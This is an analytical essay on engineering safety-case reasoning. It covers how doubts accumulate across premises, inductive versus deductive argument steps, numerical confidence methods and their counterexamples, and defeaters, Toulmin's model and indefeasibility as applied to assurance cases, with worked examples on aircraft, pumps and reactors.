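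Small doubts add up to a large one in a deep argument. If every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, an argument with four levels has 256 premises at the bottom. If confidence in each premise is 99%, the product is below 8%, and the sum of the doubts is over 100%, so the bound gives no information. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how aircraft can be so safe if such figures are right. They answer partly that aircraft have redundant systems, and controllers that correct small errors by recalculating many times a second. An aircraft can therefore be safe even if some premises in its safety argument are false, and neither formula accounts for this.

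Rough grades can hide how much doubt accumulates. In their first paper on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" is a "medium". If "high" means 99%, the product is about 86% for 15 "highs" and 78% for 25. If it means 95%, the figure they use for "high" elsewhere in the paper, the product is about 46% for 15 and 28% for 25.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, because the results are very low for any large case and hardly depend on how the argument is built.

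### What an inductive step adds

The bound relies on a false conclusion always having a false premise. Inductive steps don't guarantee this, so the sum needs another term. Writing *p* for all the premises together:

- doubt(c) ≤ doubt(p₁) + … + doubt(pₙ) + P(c is false, given p)

If an argument has 25 premises, each 99% probable, and a 3% inductive gap, its conclusion is at least 72% probable. If the premises are independent, the probability is 0.78 × 0.97, or about 75%.

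In the same first paper, Bloomfield and Rushby leave out the last term. They say that even if some steps are not deductive, it is sound, though often very conservative, to take the doubt in a claim as no worse than the sum of the doubts in its subclaims. This is wrong as stated. Someone who is certain that a die is fair may conclude that the next throw won't be a six, and that conclusion has a doubt of one in six even though the premise has none. Perhaps they meant subclaims that are not *independent*, for which the sum is the right fallback. Their later derivation of the bound assumes that the subclaims imply the claim, and so does Rushby's use of it in 2020.

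The remark becomes true if the sum includes the doubt about the missing premise. In their later report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a strict assessor would give no confidence to a claim that rests on an inductive step, and that this zero would spread to the top of the case. Their software lets people replace the zero by hand. Entering zero is safe, but it gives a step with a good record the same confidence as one with no support. If 200 earlier steps of the same kind failed 3% of the time, it is more useful to enter a doubt of 3%.

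### Likely steps do not chain

A record like that can mislead when it covers only one step of a longer argument. Suppose a workshop owns ten pumps that were in a flood, and nine of them have passed a pressure test. Another 91 pumps, which were never in a flood, have also passed. Those 91 are free of corrosion, and all the flooded pumps are corroded. An engineer reasons about one of the flooded pumps in two steps:

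- The pump was in the flood, so it has probably passed the test (9 out of 10).
- It has passed the test, so it is probably free of corrosion (91 out of 100).

Both figures are correct, but the pump is certainly corroded. The second step uses the proportion of *all* tested pumps that are free of corrosion, when the engineer needs the proportion among *flooded* pumps that passed, which is zero. Write A for being in the flood, B for passing the test and C for being free of corrosion. Then:

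- P(C, given A) ≥ P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Nothing like this can happen with deductive steps. If every pump that passes the test is free of corrosion, that includes the flooded ones.

The example strengthens Rushby's argument that inductive steps undermine step-by-step review, even if the author attaches a record of how often such steps fail. A reviewer who looked only at the second step would find an accurate record of 91 successes in 100 and approve it, missing the warning in the step below that the record doesn't apply. To trust a failure rate, someone has to know that nothing elsewhere in the case sets this system apart from those in the record.

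Making the steps deductive doesn't remove the danger. The engineer could add the premise "if this pump passed the test, it is free of corrosion" and cite the same 91 pumps out of 100. The doubts would then seem to add up to 10% + 9% = 19%. But for a flooded pump, the added premise is 90% likely to be false, so the correct sum is 10% + 90% = 100%. The bound holds even if the premises aren't independent, but only if people judge all the doubts on the same information. The advantage of the deductive version is that it makes a claim about this particular pump, which anyone who remembers the flood can object to.

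### Lotteries and prefaces

Accepting each premise that passes a threshold leads to a well-known puzzle, even if people judge every doubt correctly. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined a lottery in which exactly one ticket wins. With 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing. Someone who accepts any claim that is at least 99% probable must therefore accept, for every ticket, that it will lose. Together, these 1,000 claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

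Kyburg's solution was to deny that people who accept several claims must also accept their conjunction. Rushby can't adopt it, because a reasoning step in an assurance case joins its subclaims into a conjunction.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them, but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, about three are probably false, and the chance that all are true is only 5%. Similarly, the reviewers of a safety case with 300 premises may have good reason to accept each premise and also good reason to think that some are false.

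Suppose a plant has 1,000 valves that fail independently, each 99.9% likely to last the year. An argument that no valve will fail this year could have 1,000 premises, one for each valve lasting the year. Every premise passes a 99% threshold, and together they deductively imply the conclusion, but the probability of the conclusion is only 37%. Rushby allows the threshold to differ from claim to claim, so he could set a higher one for the valves, but how high depends on how many premises the argument has. To keep the total doubt to 10%, the sum rule requires 99.99% for each of 1,000 premises. Reviewers therefore can't assess the evidence entirely piece by piece.

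An author could also dismiss an unwelcome possibility by dividing it into many unlikely cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious accident, which could happen in 40 ways, each with a probability of 0.5%. For each way, the claim that the accident won't happen like that is 99.5% probable. If a probability of 99% is enough to accept a claim, the author can accept all 40 claims and conclude that there will be no accident. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) proves a related result about rules that accept whatever is probable enough. If a statement is equivalent to "one of these N cases is true" and N is large enough, such rules give a reason to reject each case, and the original statement can never be warranted.

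Keeping a separate tally of doubt exposes these tricks. Forty doubts of 0.5% still add up to 20%, however finely the author divides the accident. Bloomfield and Rushby keep such a tally alongside their yes-or-no judgement of whether a case is sound. But the slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describe their software, say that the tally is "not used for overall decisions", only to find weak spots, compare arguments and assess remaining risks. A tally that can't block approval doesn't solve the paradox, because a case can still be declared sound when its tally suggests that the conclusion is probably false.

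Bloomfield and Rushby already accept this for doubts that engineers have decided to tolerate. They say that when an automated checker can't settle some questions about a program and people review them instead, ten such cases might be acceptable but a hundred would not. The same reasoning applies to premises that narrowly pass their thresholds.

### Numbers on every step

Many researchers assign a number to the confidence in each step, so that weak reasoning and weak evidence both lower confidence in the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found twelve such proposals in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

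Bayesian networks, like the one Rushby built for software testing, can represent premises that depend on each other, but someone has to work out the dependencies. One of the twelve methods, by Denney, Pai and Habli, instead builds a network that roughly copies the shape of the argument and calculates confidence in each claim as a weighted average of the items below it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the dependencies aren't in the argument, so nobody can derive them from it automatically. For instance, an argument about testing may not show that the software and the oracle come from the same specification.

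A probability of 50% for a claim may reflect a great deal of balanced evidence or none at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting people leave part of their belief uncommitted. If someone uses the evidence to assign 70% to a claim and 10% to its negation, and leaves 20% uncommitted, the *belief* in the claim is 70% and its *plausibility*, which includes the uncommitted part, is 90%.

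The main difficulty is combining several sources. Dempster's original rule multiplies their figures, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest to total 100%. Suppose one expert thinks a failure was 99% likely to come from a sensor and 1% from a cable, while another says 99% software and 1% cable. The cable is the only cause both consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made examples of this kind famous. Researchers have since proposed many other rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take this variety as a sign that the question is unsettled.

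Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). A fourth number, the base rate, is the share of the uncertainty that is added to belief to give a single probability for the claim.

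Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply this to "safety contracts", which promise that a system will meet certain guarantees if certain assumptions hold. They trained an image classifier on traffic signs, and it recognised 500 of 510 signs for construction sites. They took the assumptions, such as a working camera, to be very likely true, with an expected probability of 91%. They then combined the figures using the subjective-logic version of this formula:

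- P(guarantees) = P(assumptions hold) × P(guarantees, if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(guarantees, if they fail)

The second product improves on the sum of doubts, which ignores the chance that a system is safe even though a premise is false. For this product, Herd and colleagues need a claim that the system will detect when its assumptions fail and switch itself off. They suppose that nothing is known about this claim, so the opinion on it is 100% uncertain, with an expected probability of 50%.

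The reported result for the top claim is 98%, but with these inputs the formula gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. The combined opinion is 89% belief, 1.8% disbelief and 9.2% uncertainty, and dividing the uncertainty equally between belief and disbelief also gives 94%. To reach 98%, almost all of the uncertainty has to be counted as belief. Total ignorance about what happens when the camera fails therefore does not reduce the 98% figure. It does reduce the lower end of the 95% interval, from 96.4% for the classifier alone to 89.6% for the top claim.

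Herd and colleagues call their approach deductive, but they allow the guarantees to fail while the assumptions hold, so in Rushby's terms the step is inductive. They also claim that the classifier recognises *each* construction sign, and cite as evidence a test in which it missed ten. The test refutes that claim and is good evidence only for a claim about how often the classifier succeeds.

### Twelve methods and their altered examples

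Most proposals of this kind come with one worked example and a reasonable-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway, who both worked at NASA, considered a single example weak evidence, since a method can give a sensible answer in one case and a bad one in another. Only two of the twelve proposals included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples for ten methods, then looked for inputs that would give implausible results. Where possible, they kept the original argument and formulas so that nobody could blame those results on misuse of the method.

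Graydon and Holloway found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Rushby, and later Bloomfield and Rushby, reported that all twelve had failed, which overstates the result. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may operate.

The most striking counterexample concerns a Bayesian-network method by Zhao and colleagues. Their example argues that a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list:

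| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% |

An engineer who is almost sure the list is incomplete would therefore be nearly as confident in the system as one who is almost sure it is complete.

In other counterexamples, many strong subclaims outweigh a weak one, as when 19 have strong support and one has almost none. Dividing the argument differently can also change the result. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak subclaim is still at 50%.

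Bloomfield and Rushby think their 2025 method avoids these problems, mainly because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a logical review. Reviewers would reject a side-claim held with 0.01% confidence, or a subclaim with almost no support, before any calculation. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard example, this gives the much more sensible figures of 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete and 76.5% when confidence in it is 85%.

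How they combine the subclaims depends on why the argument has several of them. Their own example has three, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Independent, all needed | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the previous ones | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, the last two being conditional probabilities | 76.1% |
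| Each covers a separate share of the concerns | Average, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The last rule applies when two different methods check the same claim. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Multiplying the doubts is correct if either method would be enough by itself, because the claim is then false only if both have gone wrong.

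The weighted average is harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for arguments over hazards. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the concern, another alone for 30% and everything else for 10%, and the confidences that the engineers have dealt with them are 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. But if the system is safe only when the engineers have dealt with all three, the probability that it is safe can be at most 80%, the lowest of the three confidences. The average is the probability that the system will cope with the next problem, if the weights are the probabilities that the problem will be of each kind.

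A prior logical review reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose reviewers accept any subclaim at 90% or more, and an argument has 19 subclaims at 99.9% and one at 90%. The equally weighted average is 99.4%, but a claim that needs all twenty can be at most 90% probable. Graydon and Holloway make the same objection about many subclaims, using more extreme numbers.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the objection about dividing subclaims contrived, arguing that if an author splits a test campaign into ten parts, each part gives less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence but not of claims, because confidence that the engineers have dealt with every electrical hazard can't be higher than confidence that they have dealt with any one of them. Splitting the claim therefore tends to raise the average. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted formula can avoid this if the author also splits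 the weight, but the equally weighted version can't.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) responds to criticism of the numerical methods by proposing a three-valued logic instead. This avoids false precision, but three values can't show how many small doubts have accumulated.

### Doubt about very small risks

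For systems that must almost never fail, the doubt left in an argument can matter more than its conclusion. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, calls this doubt inevitable because even the best analysts can't be completely certain that an accident is as unlikely as they say. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to show how wrong such assessments can be.

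Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a simple calculation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, as their makers claimed, but the other 10% are much worse, at 10⁻². For a passenger who knows nothing else about a new model, the risk per flight is at most:

- 90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

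This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the claim is wrong. Improving the claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would therefore not noticeably change the total. The total is also the same whether the 10% doubt comes from a premise or from a gap in the reasoning.

Safe operation reduces the risk. A model with an accident probability of 10⁻² per flight has less than one chance in 20,000 of completing 1,000 flights without an accident. If a new model does so, the risk in Strigini's example falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The size of this reduction depends on the accident probability assumed for a bad model, because a model at 10⁻⁴ per flight would complete 1,000 flights without an accident about nine times out of ten.

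Rushby uses similar reasoning to explain why only 90% confidence might be enough to certify an aircraft's software. If the software has no faults, it can't fail, so 90% confidence that it has none gives at least a 90% chance of no critical failure over any number of flights. Strigini and Povyakalo showed that, even under the worst assumptions about the faults, the chance is well above 90% if the number of flights already completed safely is more than a tenth of the total. Test flights can't cover a tenth of a fleet's lifetime, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking ahead only about six months at first, when few aircraft are flying, and then using each safe period as evidence for a longer one.

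Strigini adds that analysts often have a weaker "backup" claim that they don't use. They may be able to show that the accident probability is no more than 10⁻⁴ even if the figure of 10⁻⁷ is wrong. If they were certain of this backup, the risk in the airliner example would fall from about 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵, before the first passenger flight. In a deductive argument where 10⁻⁷ is taken as fact, the backup claim is redundant. Regulators like to see such material anyway, and Strigini thinks they are right.

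## Warrants, defeaters and the case for inductive steps

Engineers who accept inductive steps find backup claims useful. They regard every part of a safety case as fallible, including the measurements, the list of hazards and the figure of 10⁻⁷. They therefore want whoever writes a step to state how strongly the subclaims support the claim and what discovery would overturn it. Someone writing a deductive step does neither. They state "the analysts found every hazard" as flatly as "the tank holds 500 litres", so readers have to recognise for themselves that the first claim is more doubtful.

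Reasoning is *defeasible* if new information can overturn its conclusion while all its premises remain true. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird may reasonably conclude that it can fly, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Deductive reasoning is not defeasible. If p implies c, then p together with any further premise also implies c, so new information can overturn c only by casting doubt on p. Many engineers understandably think of safety arguments as defeasible, since they will learn a good deal about a plant during the decades it runs.

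### Toulmin's model

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic neglects the kinds of reasoning people use most. In one of his examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin divided such arguments into six elements, which fit the hazard argument as follows:

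| Element | What it contributes | In the hazard argument |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts the arguer starts from | The engineers have mitigated all identified hazards |
| Claim | The conclusion | The system is safe |
| Warrant | A general rule for getting from the data to the claim | Systems like this are safe once engineers have mitigated the hazards that a competent team identified |
| Backing | Reasons to trust the warrant | Only 6 of 200 earlier analyses turned out to have missed a serious hazard |
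| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | Very probably |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions to the warrant | Unless the analysts missed a hazard, two hazards are dangerous together, or the operator uses the system somewhere new |

The developers of CAE and GSN both acknowledged Toulmin's influence. Rushby matches Toulmin's warrant with the written justification of a step, his backing with a confidence claim and his rebuttal with a negated assumption. He finds that assurance cases generally leave out Toulmin's qualifier, and thinks that anyone who uses inductive steps should include one. Advocates of inductive steps object that deductive steps don't show how strong the support is, but an ordinary GSN arrow doesn't show it either, so omitting the qualifier weakens their case in practice.

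Carroll's tortoise, who kept asking for one more premise, helps to explain why Toulmin separated the warrant from the data. An argument eventually needs a rule for drawing its conclusion, and that rule can't be another premise. Rushby can agree, since he also asks for a justification alongside each step, but he and Toulmin disagree about whether the rule may have exceptions.

### Whether safety needs its own logic

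Cassano and Maibaum want to use Toulmin's pattern as the basis for an inference system, a set of rules that would determine which safety arguments are properly formulated. In their slides, they call classical logic inadequate for this purpose and list uncertainty and defeasibility among its shortcomings. In their example of the pattern, an expert has examined some evidence and concluded that c is true, so presumably c is true, unless the expert's credentials are inadequate or something has spoiled the evidence. In classical logic, c doesn't follow from an expert's saying so, but safety cases often depend on expert judgement.

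Setting the argument out this way helps reviewers ask whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the expert has usually been right, and how the credentials were evaluated. However, the pattern has no rule for deciding when the answers are good enough. Cassano and Maibaum also ask what the confidence value c should be, which the pattern doesn't settle either.

Another of Cassano and Maibaum's examples suggests that classical logic can do more than they allow. Someone argues that a reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, will work when the temperature becomes critical. If the system were going to fail, the tests would have revealed the problem, so a failure would show that the test conditions were inadequate. But the conditions were adequate, so the system will work. They suspect a fallacy here, because someone must establish by other means that the test conditions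 were adequate. But the inference is valid in classical logic. The argument's weak point is the premise that the conditions were adequate, which has to mean that the tests would have revealed any failure.

Rushby takes the same view of safety arguments in general, and calls Toulmin's influence on the field "unfortunate". Logic separates reasoning from subject matter. Anyone who accepts A and that A implies B must accept B, whatever A and B mean, and a computer can check the inference. Toulmin gave up this separation to deal with topics such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on any premises. Engineers who disagree about whether a hazard was missed are disagreeing about the plant, so their doubts concern the premises, and Rushby sees no need to change the logic.

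This is a good objection to inventing a new logic, but not to using inductive steps. An engineer can read "very probably" as a statement about P(c | p), the probability of the claim given the premises, and ordinary probability theory uses classical logic. Adding a 3% gap to the sum of the doubts requires no other kind of reasoning. To rule out inductive steps, Cassano and Maibaum would also have to show that probability is inadequate.

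Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed logics for defeasible reasoning. Some resolve conflicts by preferring the more specific rule, so that a rule about penguins overrides one about birds. Rushby thinks these logics suit a robot whose cameras disagree, or an emergency doctor whose test results are still arriving, because both have to act on the information they have. He wants the people preparing an assurance case to resolve the conflict, record their reasons and then argue deductively. They usually have time to do this before a system goes into service, but afterwards its operators may have to act on incomplete information, as the doctor does. For example, a hospital that learns of a new fault in its insulin pumps has to decide whether to keep using them while engineers are still debating the safety case.

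### Three kinds of defeater

Defeaters, the specific objections that reviewers can attach to a case, come in three kinds. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and later writers added undermining ones. Each can arise for the hazard argument:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. For example, the system injured an operator last week.
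- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the premises. For example, the analysts didn't consider maintenance work.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt a premise. For example, nobody fitted the relief valve that was supposed to control one of the hazards.

Pollock's terms are easily confused with Toulmin's. Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a list of exceptions to the warrant, and these exceptions are usually undercutting rather than rebutting defeaters in Pollock's sense.

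In 2015 Rushby thought that this classification added little to human review, but by 2020 recommended it as a guide for examining a case systematically. It helps in deciding what to do next. After the injury, the engineers know that the system is unsafe but may not know why. The system may still be safe despite the objection about maintenance, and someone has to analyse the maintenance work to find out.

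An undercutting defeater can be hard to notice because it may come from another part of the case, as the flood did in the example of the corroded pumps.

### Challenging a case while writing it

In 2025 Hawkins, lead author of the 2011 paper on assurance claim points, proposed a safety-case method centred on challenges. He regards safety arguments as mostly inductive and considers Toulmin's elements essential to them. He thinks the existing notations are good enough and the problem lies in the process. Reviewers usually look for challenges only when the case is finished, so developers have little reason to look for weaknesses themselves, and the challenges come too late to influence the design.

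Hawkins therefore asks developers to stop after each level of the argument and list the significant challenges to it, even if no evidence supports them yet. For each challenge they can choose among five responses:

- rebut it
- change the system or the argument
- add a confidence argument
- add an argument about how people will operate the system
- arrange to monitor for the problem once the system is in use

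His example is again an insulin pump, with a hazard log that lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers consider whether the design document matches the manufactured pump, whether users might modify the pump or use it in unplanned ways, and whether the log is complete. They rebut the challenge about modifications with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. They also learn that materials in infusion pumps have caused allergic reactions, so they add this hazard to the log and a corresponding claim to the argument. To address the broader doubt about whether the log is complete, they write a confidence argument and plan a system for users to report new hazards.

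The reporting system is a strength of this approach because it gives people a way to act on doubts that remain after approval. Such a system is also compatible with a deductive argument, but an author who has asserted that the list is complete has less reason to think of it.

The confidence argument is weaker. It appeals to the rigour of the hazard analysis, the experience of the people involved and the thoroughness of their review. But the log from that analysis omitted a hazard known from earlier pumps, and the confidence argument doesn't address the omission. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe", and Hawkins also counts "adequately" as a qualification. But he defines the term by how far the developers have reduced the risk, so it doesn't show how strongly the argument supports the claim.

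Challenges can themselves be challenged, as Hawkins shows with a security example. Developers claim to have identified all threats through a structured brainstorm. One challenge is that a threat is missing from their register, which rebuts the claim. Another is that structured brainstorming is a poor method, which undercuts the argument. The developers reply that the missing threat is unrealistic in the system's operating environment, and that standards recommend structured brainstorms. The diagram then shows both challenges crossed out and the original claim unchanged.

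The claim's meaning has nevertheless changed, because a threat is missing from the register and "all threats" now has to mean "all realistic threats". An author who wanted a deductive step would have to state this restriction, and reviewers could then ask who decides which threats are realistic. Hawkins keeps a record of the exchange, where a careful reader could find the restriction, but he suggests hiding such records from the main diagram to avoid clutter.

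Hawkins has illustrated the method only with this simple pump. He leaves trials on more complex systems, and by independent developers, to future work.

### Counting the doubts removed

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, make defeaters the main subject of the argument. In *eliminative argumentation*, confidence in a claim grows as people identify and remove reasons to doubt it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who described a similar way of testing theories in 1620. On this view, repeating a test that has already succeeded a thousand times adds little confidence compared with a test that excludes a new kind of fault. Goodenough and colleagues' "confidence maps", which Rushby describes as a kind of dual to GSN, show the ways in which a claim could fail and how the engineers have dealt with each.

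They also proposed a measure of confidence. If engineers have considered ten defeaters and the argument has withstood eight, its "Baconian probability" is 8 out of 10. Rushby objects that this is not a probability in the mathematical sense, and that people can inflate it by proposing many similar defeaters that are easy to answer.

Suppose that eight of the ten doubts are trivial, with a probability of 0.1% each, and the other two are serious, with a probability of 5% each. The probabilities add up to 10.8%. Removing the eight trivial doubts scores 8 out of 10 but leaves a total of 10%, while removing the two serious ones scores only 2 out of 10 but leaves 0.8%.

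Engineers could correct for this by weighting the doubts, but they would still have to allow for doubts that nobody has listed. Suppose that before any investigation a claim has a 70% probability of being true. Ten listed problems, of which at most one can be present, have a probability of 2% each, and there is a 10% probability that the claim is false for some unlisted reason. The engineers then exclude the listed problems one by one, learning nothing about the unlisted ones:

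| Listed doubts removed | Claim is true | False for a listed reason | False for an unlisted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 83.3% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

Confidence in the claim grows with every doubt removed, as Goodenough and colleagues say it should. But a perfect score still leaves a doubt of 12.5%, and the score would be the same if the unlisted reasons for doubt had started at 1% or 40%. A score of "8 of 10" therefore measures progress through the list. To learn anything about the claim, people also need to know how serious the remaining doubts are and how good the list is.

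The search for doubts can provide some evidence of how complete the list is. Suppose reviewers working separately raise 50 objections, counting repeats, 5 of which only one reviewer raised. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Turing's estimates the probability that the next objection will be new at 5/50, or 10%, which would be a good reason to keep looking. But the formula doesn't estimate how serious a new objection would be, and it can't account for problems that no reviewer would think of.

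If the list of doubts is complete, eliminative argumentation becomes deductive. Write D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ for the possible reasons why a claim c might be false. Completeness means that c can be false only if at least one of them holds:

- NOT c IMPLIES (D₁ OR D₂ OR … OR Dₙ)

This is logically equivalent to:

- (NOT D₁ AND NOT D₂ AND … AND NOT Dₙ) IMPLIES c

The second formula is an ordinary deductive step with one subclaim for each doubt. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow such arguments in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* by using "exact defeaters", each of which is the negation of the claim it points to. Refuting an exact defeater establishes the claim. When they wrote, their software did not yet support reasoning with refuted claims.

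Rushby would still not make defeaters the main focus. A defeater needs a positive argument to defeat, and he thinks the most searching objections come from asking how the system is meant to achieve safety. He also complains that there is no criterion for when a collection of defeaters is complete. This complaint is awkward for him because he later adopted a standard that requires authors to deal with every defeater.

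### The stopped clock and Tom Grabit

The standard is *indefeasibility*, which Rushby takes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Philosophers since Plato have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell gave an example that challenges this analysis. In Rushby's version, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Looking at a clock is normally a good justification, but most people would deny that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963.

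Engineers would probably say that Alice should have considered whether the clock was working. Frank Ramsey suggested that knowledge must come from a reliable process, but "reliable process" then needs a definition. Other philosophers proposed that the justification must have no defeaters, which are further claims that would make the belief unjustified if the person came to believe them. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, so she doesn't know the time.

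Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson showed in 1969 that this condition is too strict. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Unknown to us, his mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Also unknown to us, she has dementia, and Tom has no twin. Her statement is a defeater because hearing it alone would make us doubt what we saw. Yet we seem to know that Tom stole the book. So the condition must be that there are no *undefeated* defeaters. But whatever defeats a defeater may itself have defeaters, and Rushby sees the threat of an infinite regress.

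Rushby keeps the philosophers' requirement of indefeasibility but drops their requirement that the belief be true, because only an omniscient being could check it. Reviewers can't check the claim "this plant is safe" against the truth, only against the reasons for believing it. He also thinks Gettier's puzzles matter little for assurance, because they concern poorly justified beliefs that turn out to be true by luck, and an engineer should reject a poorly justified belief anyway. For Rushby, a case is justified indefeasibly if no new information would make us retract our belief in it or, "more realistically", if we cannot imagine any such information.

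The strict version of indefeasibility makes the truth condition unnecessary. If a plant is unsafe, learning this would make us retract our belief that it is safe, so only true claims can pass. But then reviewers can no more check indefeasibility than they can check truth. Under the relaxed version, a false claim can pass, and it passes more easily if the reviewers lack imagination. If Alice has never heard of a clock stopping, she can't think of a defeater for her belief about the time, so the belief meets the standard.

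To exclude Alice, the relaxed version must also require that suitable people have looked hard for defeaters. Rushby does ask for vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. With this addition, indefeasibility is a reasonable standard of diligence, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing.

Critics object that nobody can know whether all the defeaters have been found. Rushby answers that the standard is valuable because it is demanding, and that authors can turn doubts about completeness into questions about evidence, as they do with missed hazards. He adds that an indefeasible case contains answers to all credible objections, so its authors can quickly dismiss any that reviewers raise. This works only for objections the authors have already considered, and a record of past answers can't show that no new ones will arise. The critics are therefore right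 about the strict version of the standard, but it can still be a useful aim, and engineers who accept inductive steps could adopt it too.

Rushby rejects inductive steps between claims because such a step has a gap that a defeater could fill. But he accepts inductive steps from evidence to claims, and these can be defeated too. He deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of defeat. In "graduated" defeat, the evidence is incomplete to some degree, as all testing is, and engineers can manage the doubt by testing more. In "noetic" defeat, something is wrong with the whole basis of the evidence, for example because the engineers tested the wrong version of the software. He wants authors to eliminate noetic defeaters and manage graduated ones.

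This distinction is helpful, but it also applies to reasoning steps. An analysis of the wrong plant gives no reason to believe that the right one is safe. A 3% chance that a good analysis missed a hazard is a matter of degree, and a second analysis can reduce it. The distinction therefore gives Rushby no new reason to treat the two kinds of step differently.

### The same worry in two forms

Suppose a reviewer of the hazard argument says that the analysts may have missed a hazard. To Rushby, the author has left out the side-claim that they found every hazard. To Hawkins, the reviewer has raised a challenge that undercuts the argument. With p for the premises, c for the claim and d for the defeater, the two versions are:

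- Inductive: p SUGGESTS c, UNLESS d
- Deductive: (p AND NOT d) IMPLIES c

The translation is exact if d covers every situation in which p is true and c is false, but not if d covers only missed hazards. When it is exact, the two authors rely on the same facts about the plant, and both sets of reviewers have to ask whether d is true.

In the deductive version, the reviewer's objection becomes an undermining defeater because it attacks the premise NOT d. Every successful objection to a deductive step must likewise undermine a premise, because nobody can consistently accept all the premises and deny the claim. Even last week's injury has to count against one of the premises.

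The versions can differ over who has to show whether d holds. If "unless" means that the conclusion stands until someone establishes d, the author can wait for an objection instead of checking for missed hazards. An author who adds NOT d as a premise has to support it before anyone may rely on the conclusion. The deductive rule is better for safety, since otherwise a hazard that nobody looked for would count as absent. Hawkins avoids most of this problem by making developers respond to significant challenges even before there is any evidence for those challenges.

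Bloomfield and colleagues also put the burden on the case's author once someone has raised a doubt. In Assurance 2.0, even a vague doubt such as "I think there is something wrong here" makes the claim it affects *unsupported*, along with the claims that depend on it, up to the top of the case. If investigation confirms the doubt, the claim normally remains unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. GSN has a similar notation for challenges but leaves experts to judge their wider effects.

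Bloomfield and colleagues treat active defeaters as temporary. Engineers either refute a defeater or repair the case, and may then keep the defeater as a comment for later readers. Toulmin's rebuttal, by contrast, stays in the argument, so people who operate the system can see from "unless the staff use the pump in an unplanned way" what to watch for. The premise "the staff use the pump as planned" contains the same information, provided that someone keeps checking it after approval.

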